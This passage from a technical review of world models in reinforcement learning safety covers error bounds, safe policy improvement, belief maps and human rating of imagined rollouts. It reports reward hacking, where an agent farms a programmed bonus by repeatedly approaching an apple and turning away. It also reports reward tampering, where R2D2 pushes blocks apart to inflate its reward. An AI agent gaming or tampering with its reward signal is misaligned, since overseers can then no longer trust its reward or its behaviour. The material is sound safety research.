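The first term is the largest possible return. The older version of the lemma, γδ/(1 − γ)², counts a new error of size δ at every step, even after the model has already misplaced all the probability there is. This makes it useless at high discount factors, as the figures for δ = 0.02 show:

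| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Older bound on the error | Tight bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 66 |
| 0.997 (as in DreamerV3) | 333 | 2,216 | 290 |

The tight bound is better, but at 0.997 it still allows an error as large as 87% of the largest possible return. An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the bound compared with the truly best policy, because the model may overestimate the return of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one.

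In the worst case, the agent in reality stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the model predicts a 2% chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave. Every error lowers the predicted reward, and none is undone later. Most environments are less extreme, although irreversible damage, such as a broken vase, has this structure.

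δ also cannot be measured for a robot with a camera, because it is a maximum over every state, including those the agent has never seen. Moreover, it can be as large for a near miss as for a complete failure. If a model predicts with certainty that the vase will stand a millimetre to the left of where it ends up, its δ is 1, because it assigned all of its probability to the wrong outcome.

For latent states, which are lists of numbers, it makes more sense to measure distance. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a proof for models without randomness. If each prediction is off by at most e, and the real dynamics stretch the distance between two nearby states by at most a factor L at each step, then

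error after k steps ≤ e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

The bound depends heavily on L. After 50 steps it is about 10e if L is 0.9, 50e if L is 1, and more than 1,100e if L is 1.1. Small differences die out when a cart is braking, but a small difference determines whether a vase rocking on its edge falls. The proof also assumes that the limit e holds at every state the rollout visits, which is hard to check in advance because a rollout can drift into states unlike any in the training data.

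### A safe planning horizon

The strict definition of exploitation counts even trivial reversals, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also introduces a tolerance ε (epsilon). A model is ε-exploitable if one policy scores higher than another by more than ε in the model but lower by more than ε in reality. In the bridge example, the margin is 2 in reality and 1 in the model, so the reversal counts for any tolerance below 1.

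Suppose such a reversal exists. Going from reality to the model must then change the gap between the two policies by more than 2ε in total, so the return of at least one of them must change by more than ε. The simulation lemma caps that change. If the cap is no higher than ε, the reversal can't happen. Solving for the point where the cap equals ε gives the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

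Reversals larger than ε are impossible as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most H. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon, is roughly how far ahead the agent's rewards still matter. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 1,

H = (2 + √200) / 2 ≈ 8.07

so the discount factor can be at most about 0.876. This isn't a rule to stop imagining after eight steps. The agent may look as far ahead as it likes, but a reward eight steps away has to count for only about a third of its face value.

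Longer horizons need much more accurate models. With a tolerance of ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so doubling the horizon requires cutting the error δ to roughly a quarter. For a discount factor of 0.99, δ would have to be about 1 in 9,800. A tolerance of 1 is very strict when returns can reach 100, but even a tolerance of 10 would require an error of about 1 in 900.

A robot with a lower discount factor makes fewer mistakes about the distant future because it gives distant rewards little weight, but it also mostly disregards any harm that arrives late.

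### Staying close to the current policy

Another approach is to limit how far the agent moves away from behaviour it has already tried. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) uses this limit to obtain safe policy improvement, which means that a new policy won't be substantially worse than the one it replaces. The paper's bound uses the model's average error in the situations that the current policy visits, which an agent can estimate from its own experience.

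A model can have a low average error and still make a serious mistake, as one of their examples shows. An agent nearly always takes an action that eventually leads to a reward of 1 per step. Another action leads to a region where all rewards are negative, but the agent almost never goes there. The model can therefore assign a reward of 20 to a state in that region while its average error stays close to zero. The best policy in the model then goes straight to that state.

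Delgrange and colleagues prevent this jump by limiting the ratio between the new and the old probability of each action:

2 − C ≤ new probability / old probability ≤ C

Suppose the delivery robot currently takes the bridge 1% of the time and C is 1.1. After one update it may take the bridge between 0.9% and 1.1% of the time. It can still come to prefer the bridge, but only gradually, gathering new experience of the bridge along the way.

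If D is the largest ratio in an update, the guarantee is

real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − ζ

where the error term ζ (zeta) is

ζ = episode length × (reward error/γ + K × transition error) × [1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)]

The episode length and both errors are averages under the current policy. K reflects how sharply the predicted return can change between neighbouring latent states. With a discount factor of 0.9, episodes of 20 steps, a largest ratio of 1.05, perfect transitions and an average reward error of 0.001, ζ is about 0.65. An update that yields an improvement of 1 in the model is then guaranteed to yield at least 0.35 in reality. If the reward error is 0.01 instead, ζ is about 6.5, and the same improvement in the model doesn't guarantee any improvement in reality.

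The proof assumes that the discount factor γ is above 0.5 and that D stays below 1/γ. With a discount factor of 0.99, one update can multiply an action's probability by at most about 1.01, so raising the probability of taking the bridge from 1% to 50% would require at least 390 updates. The proof also assumes that the environment resets from time to time, that neighbouring latent states behave similarly, and that the encoder does not change during the update.

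The last assumption matters because a latent state that was adequate for the old policy may be inadequate for the new one. Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze with two corridors that look equivalent as long as the agent always turns right at the end. Going up instead gives a high reward in one corridor and a very low one in the other. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, merged the two end points into one latent state, kept turning right and earned about 4.8. Their algorithm, DeepSPI, learned to tell them apart and earned about 8. A further theorem explains this result by showing that, if the model's errors are small, states with clearly different returns are likely to stay apart in the latent space. The theorem doesn't cover differences that don't affect the return, such as whether an unrewarded vase is intact.

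DeepSPI follows the theory only loosely. It removes the incentive to exceed the allowed ratio but doesn't forbid it, and it trains the encoder and the policy together. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, it scored better overall than PPO and than a version of PPO with a similar world model but no such limit. In these tests its policy learned from real play, and the world model mainly shaped the latent states. A variant that learned its policy from imagined rollouts made progress in several games but had a lower median score than the other methods. The experiments therefore support the general approach better than they support the guarantee about planning in imagination.

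Another option is to correct the model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, accept that exploitation is practically unavoidable in theory, but point out that in practice it mostly occurs where the model is uncertain. Their method picks uncertain situations, generates two rollouts, and asks which is more realistic. If it asked which rollout does the task better, someone might choose the one where the agent slips through a wall and arrives sooner, which would reinforce the error. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the method chose situations at random. A program that knew the true rules made the comparisons, so the result doesn't show how well people would do. People also wouldn't easily spot the delivery robot's error, because a single video of a bridge holding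 is entirely realistic.

### Why a value doesn't identify a future

A model may predict reality well without showing what an agent's choice depends on. Many agents choose by comparing Q-values, their learned estimates of the return from each action. The Q-value of action a in state s is written Q(s, a). Yau and colleagues proved that one can't, in general, work out from a Q-value which future the agent expects.

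In their example, an agent first goes up or down, then makes one more choice. On either route, the better second choice gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. There is no discount, so both first moves have a value of 2. Someone who knows only that the agent values its situation at 2 cannot tell whether it expects to go up or down. Two agents with different expectations can have the same value, so any method that tries to infer the expectation from the value will be wrong for some agents.

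Values can also be uninformative when they are close but not exactly tied. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, one after another, or fly up to a single chest worth 4. With a discount of 0.95, the value is 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. These values are close even though the drone would receive four small rewards in one future and nothing until the end in the other.

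The theorem doesn't rule out other ways to investigate an agent. A tester with an accurate simulator can run the policy forward to see what the agent would do now, but this doesn't necessarily show the futures its values were based on. Yau and colleagues conclude that developers can recover those futures only by recording them while the agent learns.

### How a belief map records the expected future

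For each state and action, the belief map, H, records how often the agent expects to visit every other state and action afterwards, with later visits counting for less. The agent updates H in the same way as its Q-values.

In Q-learning, the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards a new one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

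Here α (alpha) is the learning rate and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The belief map uses the same rule, but with a mark for "this state and action occurred" in place of the reward:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [mark(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Consider a robot that goes from a corner to a shelf, where it puts down a box and earns 10. It has only one action in each place. With a learning rate of 0.5, a discount of 0.9 and everything starting at zero, learning goes like this:

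| | Expected visits to the corner, from the corner | Expected visits to the shelf, from the corner | Q-value at the corner | Q-value at the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one trip | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After two trips | 0.75 | 0.225 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After many trips | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |

In every row, the expected visits to the shelf times the reward of 10 equal the Q-value at the corner. Yau and colleagues proved that this always holds for tables that start at zero. Written out, with the sum running over all states x and actions b, the identity is

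sum of H(s, a)[x, b] × R(x, b) = Q(s, a)

The proof goes one update at a time. Both sides of the identity start at zero. Each update mixes the old entry, the latest event and the next state's entry in the same proportions for both tables, so if the identity held before the update, it holds after it. The rewards must depend only on the state and action, so the blackjack experiment adds separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

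The identity separates what the agent expects from what contributes to its choice. In the earlier vase example, the belief map for plan A would give a weight of 0.9 to the state in which the vase tips over and 0.81 to the state in which the box is on the shelf. Their rewards are 0 and 10, so the first contributes nothing and the second contributes the plan's entire value of 8.1. Yau and colleagues call everything in the map an intended outcome. By Ward and colleagues' test, the broken vase would be only a foreseen side effect, but a viewer could still see it in the map.

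A belief map adds up visits over time, though, so it doesn't show their order. It also overlays alternative futures. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) keeps the time steps apart by learning a separate expected outcome for each one. Towers and colleagues do the same for rewards alone, which shows when an agent expects rewards but not which state it expects to be in.

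### Belief and simulation in blackjack

Yau and colleagues used blackjack to compare belief maps with forward simulation. They looked at what would happen if a player holding 7 took another card while the dealer showed 5. One agent was well trained, and the other had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games and played poorly.

Forward simulation continues the game from this point and counts where each agent ends up. The belief map shows which outcomes the agent's values are based on. The poorly trained agent's map gave too much weight to going bust, and the agent tended to stop drawing cards too early. No single card can bust a hand of 7, so the overestimate must come from cards drawn later. Simulation alone would show how the agent plays, but not that it plays this way because training led it to expect too many busts.

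A difference between the belief map and the simulation doesn't always mean that the agent has learned something false. In a task where a cart balances a pole, simulation from a given start always produced the same path, while the belief map was spread over many states. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent saw only a coarse version of its position and so couldn't tell which of many similar paths it was on. In a third task, a simulated taxi had two equally good routes to its destination. Comparing the maps for its two best actions showed both routes, so the ambiguity in the theorem also appeared in an agent that had learned by itself.

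### Why the guarantee lapses for deep networks

In the proof, both tables start at zero, but neural networks start with random weights, so the identity is false before the first update. Setting the networks' initial outputs to zero wouldn't be enough to preserve it. A table update changes one entry, while a network update also changes the predictions for other states, and these changes differ between the value network and the belief network. Yau and colleagues still obtained plausible maps from deep networks, but they warn that such a map could lead people to misread an agent's intention and make a harmful correction.

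The size of a belief map is another obstacle. The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, so the agent needs 3,000 Q-values. A complete belief map has an entry for every pair of these, or nine million entries. A full map is infeasible for a robot with a camera. According to Towers and colleagues, nobody had shown by 2024 that this kind of method works in complex environments. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting a few concepts that people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of full states. "Something is broken" might be a useful concept for a household robot, but someone would have to choose it before training, so part of the problem of listing everything that could go wrong would remain.

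### What an agent's choices reveal about its model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a more optimistic theorem in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is good enough at pursuing many different goals, each made up of a series of sub-goals, its choices alone determine an approximate model of its environment, even if nobody gave it one. To recover the model, they give the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's first action shows which way it treats as more likely to succeed, and with enough of these choices they can estimate the probabilities in the model.

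For an event with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row and f is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For the bridge, with P = 0.6, n = 50 and f = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10. An agent this competent couldn't believe that the bridge holds nine times in ten.

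This doesn't contradict the result of Yau and colleagues, who assume access to a single value for a single task. Richens and colleagues can query the agent about many goals, and they recover its model of how the environment works rather than the particular future behind one decision. They also prove that this method recovers nothing from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

Two limits matter for safety. First, the method can miss rare events. With the same n and f, the estimate for an event with a true probability of 1% can be off by about two percentage points, so a competent agent may act as if the event never happens. Second, the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false wherever something can break permanently. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents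 that see only part of their environment.

### How large the errors usually are

These theorems establish what can happen and how bad it can get, but not what usually happens. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives two small examples of the gap between the bound and the actual result, each with three states, a discount of 0.9 and a very inaccurate model. With a δ of 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66, although the bound allowed 8.79. With a δ of 0.64, it was 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. The less accurate model had a much smaller reversal, so the size of a model's error is a poor guide to how much a planner will lose by relying on it.

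Measurements on trained agents are mixed. Spieler and Behnke found only small differences between predicted and actual returns over 30 test episodes of a task where a jointed pendulum has to swing upright. They attributed this to a short horizon and to replanning at every step. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports much longer rollouts for simulated robots. Errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups, but a standard technique that keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale prevented this. Compounding error therefore depends a good deal on how engineers build the model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) nevertheless concludes that no current remedy eliminates it, and that it is worst when objects touch and collide, which is also when objects such as vases break. Generated video drifts too, and benchmarks now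 measure how much.

No theorem bounds how far a neural network's belief map can be from the futures that its values depend on. A developer could multiply the map by the rewards and compare the result with the Q-value. A large difference would show that something is wrong, but the map could still be wrong even if the two matched perfectly. In the example with two routes, a map of the route the agent doesn't expect to take also gives 2. To find out whether the map is right, the developer would have to look inside the network for signs of the plan itself.

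## Experiments in which people judge imagined behaviour before the agent acts

A person can look at an imagined future and say whether they would want it to happen, even if nobody can tell what an agent's choice is based on. Several groups have built training methods on such judgements, in which a person rates hypothetical behaviour, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent looks for behaviour that the model scores highly.

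Much of this work builds on ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. They assume that the agent doesn't know how its environment works, what its user wants or which states are dangerous. The user knows what they want and which states are dangerous, but has little time to answer questions.

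### How ReQueST decides what to show

The method runs as follows:

1. Record trajectories in the environment and train a generative model on them. It learns how episodes start and how each action changes the state, so it can assign a probability to any trajectory.
2. Search for an imagined trajectory that would be useful to ask about.
3. Have a person label each step of it as good, unsafe or neutral.
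4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far. It consists of four classifiers, and each label has a fixed reward, for example 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
6. Deploy an agent that uses model-predictive control, with the generative model predicting states and the reward model scoring them.

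The search in step 2 looks for four kinds of trajectory. Reddy and colleagues tried them in Car Racing, a video game seen from above:

| What the search maximises | Why a label would help | What the clips showed in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the classifiers | The answer is likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | The person may dislike what the reward model rates highly | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
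| Predicted danger | Unsafe states are rare in ordinary data | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Difference from trajectories already labelled | The answer fills a gap | The car stands still |

Usefulness alone is a poor guide, because the search could produce nonsense. ReQueST therefore picks the trajectory τ (tau) that maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

J measures one of the four kinds of usefulness, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, and λ (lambda) sets how much realism counts. Made-up numbers for the robot and the vase show the effect of λ:

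| Imagined trajectory | J | log p | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vase floats up and shatters on the ceiling | 5 | −12 | **5** | −1 | −115 |
| The robot knocks the vase over | 3 | −2 | 3 | **2** | −17 |
| The robot stands still | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | **−0.5** |

When λ is zero, the person has to judge a scene that will never happen and may make no sense to them. A very high λ shows them only ordinary behaviour, so they never label accidents.

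The best setting was an intermediate value for recognising handwritten digits and zero for a simple navigation task. In Car Racing, the clips were incomprehensible even at high values until Reddy and colleagues started each clip from a real frame and limited how far the search could alter later frames. Results there were best when the search chose only the actions and the model predicted everything else.

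### Catching reward hacking before deployment

A reward model trained on a few hundred labels will be wrong about some behaviour, and a planner that searches for high predicted reward will tend to find those mistakes. ReQueST does a similar search in imagination first and shows the resulting clips to a person. If the top-scoring clip shows behaviour they don't want, their label corrects the reward model before the agent acts.

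In the navigation task, an agent on a square map has to reach a goal in the lower left and avoid a trap in the upper right. Neither region extends into the corners. The first labelled examples showed neutral steps up and to the right, followed by good ones at the goal. From these, the reward model extrapolated that going further up and right would also be good. The high-reward queries were therefore in the top right corner, past the goal and outside the trap, and the user labelled them neutral. After a few more queries, the high-reward ones were concentrated at the goal and the danger queries in the trap.

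Reddy and colleagues then deployed the agent in the top right corner, so it had to get around the trap to reach the goal. The ReQueST reward model correctly classified all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. For comparison, they trained reward models on labelled states that an agent had reached by acting in the training environment. That agent started far from the trap and rarely encountered it, so these reward models correctly classified none of the unsafe states, and the agents using them failed 75% of the time.

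The result shows the value of asking about places the agent hasn't been, but it is weak evidence about learned world models. For this task, Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement by hand, set λ to zero and made each query a single jump to any point on the map. The "user" was a program that knew the true rewards. When they tested agents from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

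Car Racing is a better test because its generative model was learned from recordings. ReQueST again did better than the methods that used labels of real driving, mainly because that driving included little variety and few unsafe states. Leaving out the danger queries reduced ReQueST's performance more than leaving out any other kind. But the user was still a program with access to the true rewards.

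### A test with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the program with paid contractors. The agent sees a 3D arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each (160 hours in total) exploring the arena while trying not to fall. A world model was trained on their 15,000 trajectories. Contractors spent another ten hours judging imagined clips by "reward sketching", which means drawing a curve whose height at each frame shows how well the agent is doing. The first 500 clips were generated from random actions, and the next 200 came from a search for clips with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

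The resulting agent ate about two of the three apples. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. R2D2, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that received the true rewards, ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than R2D2, and all its falls were mistakes by contractors exploring the arena. Rahtz and colleagues think more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

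People did not judge one part of the reward, a bonus that Rahtz and colleagues programmed. They added it because the sketches rewarded being close to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stay there. The agent received the bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by repeatedly approaching an apple and turning sharply away. The search for high-scoring clips could not have exposed this in advance because it used only the reward model's predictions, without the bonus.

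They had also hoped to check the finished agent by watching it act inside the world model, but the model didn't stay coherent for long enough or match the actual arena closely enough. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be an option in the real world.

### When the agent can reach its own reward signal

Another version of the arena has walls and two red blocks. The distance between the blocks determines an ordinary agent's reward, so an agent that pushes them apart gets a high reward whether or not it eats apples. This is a simple case of reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that delivers its reward.

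R2D2 learned to move the blocks and barely did the task. Once the blocks were far apart, its reward stayed high until the end of the episode, and eating an apple no longer made a noticeable difference to it. ReQueST was the only method that produced an agent capable of collecting apples in this version. Its agent touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the edge in the other version. Rahtz and colleagues attribute this to how hard the blocks are to avoid in the smaller arenas.

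Two things protected the ReQueST agent. Its reward came from a network that scored images, so moving the blocks didn't change how it was scored, and contractors had given the lowest possible rating to any clip in which the agent came near a block. But the contractors were following instructions, so they didn't have to notice that the blocks carried the reward. The agent also had no way to alter the network itself. Rahtz and colleagues concede that future systems may tamper in ways that people can't recognise, and say the method will then need help from scalable oversight, meaning techniques for supervising behaviour too complex for an unaided person to judge.

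### The cost of asking

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran ReQueST in Car Racing with a person giving the labels. Each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 13 seconds to compute. The best version needed 75 clips, so the person spent about four hours waiting, on top of about 100 minutes of labelling.

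An alternative, DROPJ, lets a person generate the clips by driving inside the world model with the arrow keys, much as a person played inside Dreamer 4. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each were enough, and the driver could leave the road on purpose without damaging anything. With the same type of label, clips from these drives led to higher average scores than ReQueST's clips, but the difference between the best version of each method was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

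Playing depends on the driver thinking of the dangers, though. Kazantzidis and colleagues found a few kinds of situation that ReQueST's search had covered but the drives had not. They suggest that these were rare cases the agent doesn't need to prioritise. That isn't reassuring for safety, since accidents are often rare cases. They also suggest running a few rounds of ReQueST's search after the drives to cover such cases.

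DROPJ then shows people pairs of clips. They judge whether each clip is safe, and choose the better one only if both are. If just one clip is safe, the reward model is trained to prefer it with a target probability of 1. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is only 0.75, so driving style counts for less than safety. After 500 pairs, which took a little over an hour, the car left the road significantly less often than cars trained on plain preferences. It also slowed for turns and covered less of the track.

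The data and training time required rose quickly with complexity. When Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes and other cars, they needed 60 drives instead of 10 and 1,500 pairs instead of 500, and training the world model took 42 hours instead of 10.

Other groups have tried to choose better comparisons for people to judge. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, generated pairs of clips as a by-product of training an agent in its world model. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked on cases such as intensive care, where an agent can learn only from records. Their method trains several reward models, finds a good policy for each, and generates imagined rollouts of those policies. A person then compares the two rollouts whose ranking the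 reward models disagree about most.

In a simulation of sepsis treatment, this took 225 comparisons to get within 20 points of the best return on a scale of 100. A method that asked about recorded trajectories needed 642. Pace and colleagues also proved how the number of comparisons depends on the world model. If ε is the shortfall the designers will accept and ε_T is the shortfall that the world model's errors would cause even with perfect knowledge of the reward, the number needed grows in proportion to

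1 / (ε − ε_T)²

Suppose the designers accept a shortfall of 20 points. If the world model's errors account for 15 of them instead of 10, the gap in the formula halves and the person has to answer four times as many questions. If the errors account for all 20, the guarantee fails however many questions the person answers.

This method penalises policies for entering situations where the world model is uncertain, to keep its rollouts believable. ReQueST with a low λ instead seeks out unlikely situations. Avoiding unlikely situations saves the person from judging clips that are probably wrong, but it also means that nobody judges dangers that the records hardly cover.

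### Dangers missing from the recordings

Recordings of careful people may contain no accidents for a world model to learn from. To test how much this matters, Rahtz and colleagues deleted every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model on the rest and collected new sketches of its clips. The agent was about as safe as before in both versions of the arena.

The likely reason is that contractors gave the lowest rating as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block, so the reward model could learn to keep away without any example of a fall. This works only if the danger can be seen coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup would go from safe to broken almost instantly. They suggest training the world model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises, or relying on the agent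 to stay close to behaviour that people rated well. They add that the second approach won't always be enough. In their own arena, for example, the blocks stood between the agent and the apples.

Collecting the recordings can also cause harm. Reddy and colleagues collected theirs with random actions, which would be dangerous with a real car. They reply that one world model can serve many later tasks, so the data need not be collected again for each one. They add that designers could use safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead of random actions. Kazantzidis and colleagues propose staged accidents, such as a vehicle gently stopping against foam barriers.

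*StressDream* (2026) steers a large video model towards an unwanted event that someone describes in text, with a separate term that keeps the video plausible, much like λ in ReQueST. In driving scenes, this produced the described event more effectively than generating many videos at random and keeping the best. For robot arms, the test used the actions from 100 recorded failures, and people judged whether each generated video showed a failure. Because the test used only failures, it doesn't measure how often steering would produce a video of an accident from harmless actions. The method is also limited to events that someone has thought of.

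### Judging a flawed clip

A person who watches a generated clip has to judge both whether the behaviour is good and whether the clip shows what would really happen. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, defines outcome preservation to mean that a generated rollout succeeds or fails as the real execution would. A viewer often can't tell from the clip alone whether this holds.

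The imagined clips of the apple arena were often flawed. Apples flickered in and out of view, and some long clips degraded into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to sketch a zero if a clip became too blurry to follow, the same rating as for looking at a bare wall, so a danger hidden by the blur would have entered the training data as harmless. When the first frame didn't show the red blocks, the world model put them in arbitrary places, so the researchers made every episode start where the blocks were likely to be in view. They expect better image generators to reduce such problems.

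Kazantzidis and colleagues let people skip unclear clips instead. Two people went through the same 600 pairs, and both skipped 172 of them, partly because of hallucinations. When both answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 pairs with at least one unsafe clip (2%) and on 22 of the 97 pairs where both clips were safe (23%). The two therefore mostly agreed about visible danger, and most of their disagreements were about style.

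That pattern suits DROPJ, because it is most sensitive to errors in the answers about safety. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still almost never left the road. When they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips, its performance collapsed. But skipping could leave unusual situations without labels, if those are where a world model hallucinates most.

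Agreement between viewers also doesn't mean that the clip is accurate. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares people's verdicts on generated videos of two-armed robots with the results of the same actions in a physics simulator. The baseline video models often showed a grasp succeeding when it had failed in the simulator, so a more attentive viewer wouldn't have helped much. According to the fitted trend line, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in the simulator would appear to succeed about 18% of the time in the videos. Training a model to follow the actions more faithfully cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

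### Using people's judgements to repair the world model

In all the methods so far, people's answers train the reward model and leave the world model's mistakes in place. RENEW, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues that asks which of two rollouts is more realistic, uses the answers to change the world model's predictions. It applies the standard formula for learning from preferences, but puts the probability of each rollout where a reward would normally go:

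P(A is judged more realistic than B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Here p is the probability that the world model assigns to a rollout. Suppose it assigns 0.02 to a rollout in which the agent walks around a wall and 0.08 to one in which the agent passes through the wall. The formula then predicts that a person will prefer the first rollout 20% of the time. If the person prefers it, training raises the probability of that rollout and lowers that of the other.

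RENEW finds uncertain situations by checking where several copies of the model disagree, and it measures the disagreement again after each round of training. Besides the mazes, Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on sliding-tile puzzles and on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes in which many moves are irreversible. Prediction errors after 100,000 comparisons were as follows:

| Task | Before | Situations chosen at random | RENEW |
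|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding tiles, 3 by 3 | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Sliding tiles, 5 by 5 | 3.97 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Sokoban | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.026 |

In Sokoban, comparisons about randomly chosen situations made the model worse, apparently because they overwrote correct predictions. RENEW avoided this problem, but its advantage over random choice shrank in larger mazes. With 1,600 comparisons in 20-by-20 mazes, RENEW raised the share of correct predictions from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% for random choice. In two tasks with continuous movement, random choice did better when both methods used simple pairs, possibly because disagreement between copies is a less reliable sign of error there.

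Comparisons are also an inefficient way to train a model from scratch. It took about a million of them to reach an accuracy similar to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. The method therefore makes most sense for correcting a model that is already mostly right, when recording more data would be dangerous.

The program that answered the questions measured each prediction's exact distance from the truth, which no person could do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that testing noisy human answers is one of the most important next steps, and they aim only at blatant errors such as objects passing through walls. RENEW also draws the candidates for comparison from the model itself, so it is limited by what the model generates. If a robot's world model almost never generates a falling vase, a person comparing its rollouts will almost never have the chance to choose one.

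## Experiments in which agents imagine danger in order to avoid it

An agent like DreamerV3 generates far more rollouts than people could watch. But if its designers can specify in advance which events are harmful, the agent can learn to predict those events and score its imagined futures for harm as well as reward. ReQueST learned what was unsafe from people's labels, whereas most of the agents described next learn it from a signal computed by a program.

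### Adding a cost to the world model

Researchers usually record harm as a cost, a second number that the agent receives alongside the reward. A robot might receive a cost of 1 when it breaks a vase and 0 otherwise. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added such a signal to DreamerV3. Their world model has an extra output that predicts the cost of each latent state, and a second critic estimates the costs to come, just as the original critic estimates the return. The agent's task is then to

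maximise J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ b

Here J_reward is the expected return of policy π, J_cost is its expected discounted cost, and b is a limit the designers choose. The agent estimates J_reward and J_cost from imagined rollouts.

To turn this into a single score, Huang and colleagues use a multiplier, λ (unrelated to the λ in ReQueST):

score = J_reward(π) − λ × (J_cost(π) − b)

The multiplier changes as the agent learns. In one version of SafeDreamer, the rule is

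λ ← max(0, λ + μ × (J_cost(π) − b))

where μ (mu) sets the size of the change. As long as the cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls again, but never below zero.

In the earlier example, any penalty above 3 for breaking the vase made the robot choose plan B (return 5.4) over plan A (return 8.1). If breaking the vase has a cost of 1, the multiplier λ acts as that penalty, and plan A's discounted cost is 0.9. With a multiplier, the designers decide how much harm to accept, and the algorithm finds the penalty.

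But the limit applies only to the average. If b is 0.1, the robot can choose plan A on one trip in nine, which gives an average cost of 0.1 and raises its average return from 5.4 to 5.7. It then meets the constraint even though it breaks the vase on 11% of its trips.

The cost also makes the robot's choice depend on the vase. When λ is above 3, the robot rejects plan A but would choose it if the vase were certain to survive. A decoded image of the broken vase would therefore show why the robot rejected the plan, whereas it would not have explained the robot's choice when only the box earned a reward.

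Predicting costs also makes the world model more likely to encode the vase. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safety check based only on the latent state may otherwise have to treat a safe and an unsafe state alike. Training a classifier on a finished world model can't recover what the encoder left out. SafeDreamer avoids this problem by training the world model itself to predict costs.

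### How SafeDreamer uses the predicted costs

One version of SafeDreamer plans before each action. It samples 500 action sequences of 15 steps, predicts their rewards and safety costs, and keeps those whose cost, scaled up to a whole episode, is under the limit. Over six rounds, it then improves the sequences with the highest returns. If too few sequences are under the limit, it ranks all of them by cost alone until it finds safer ones.

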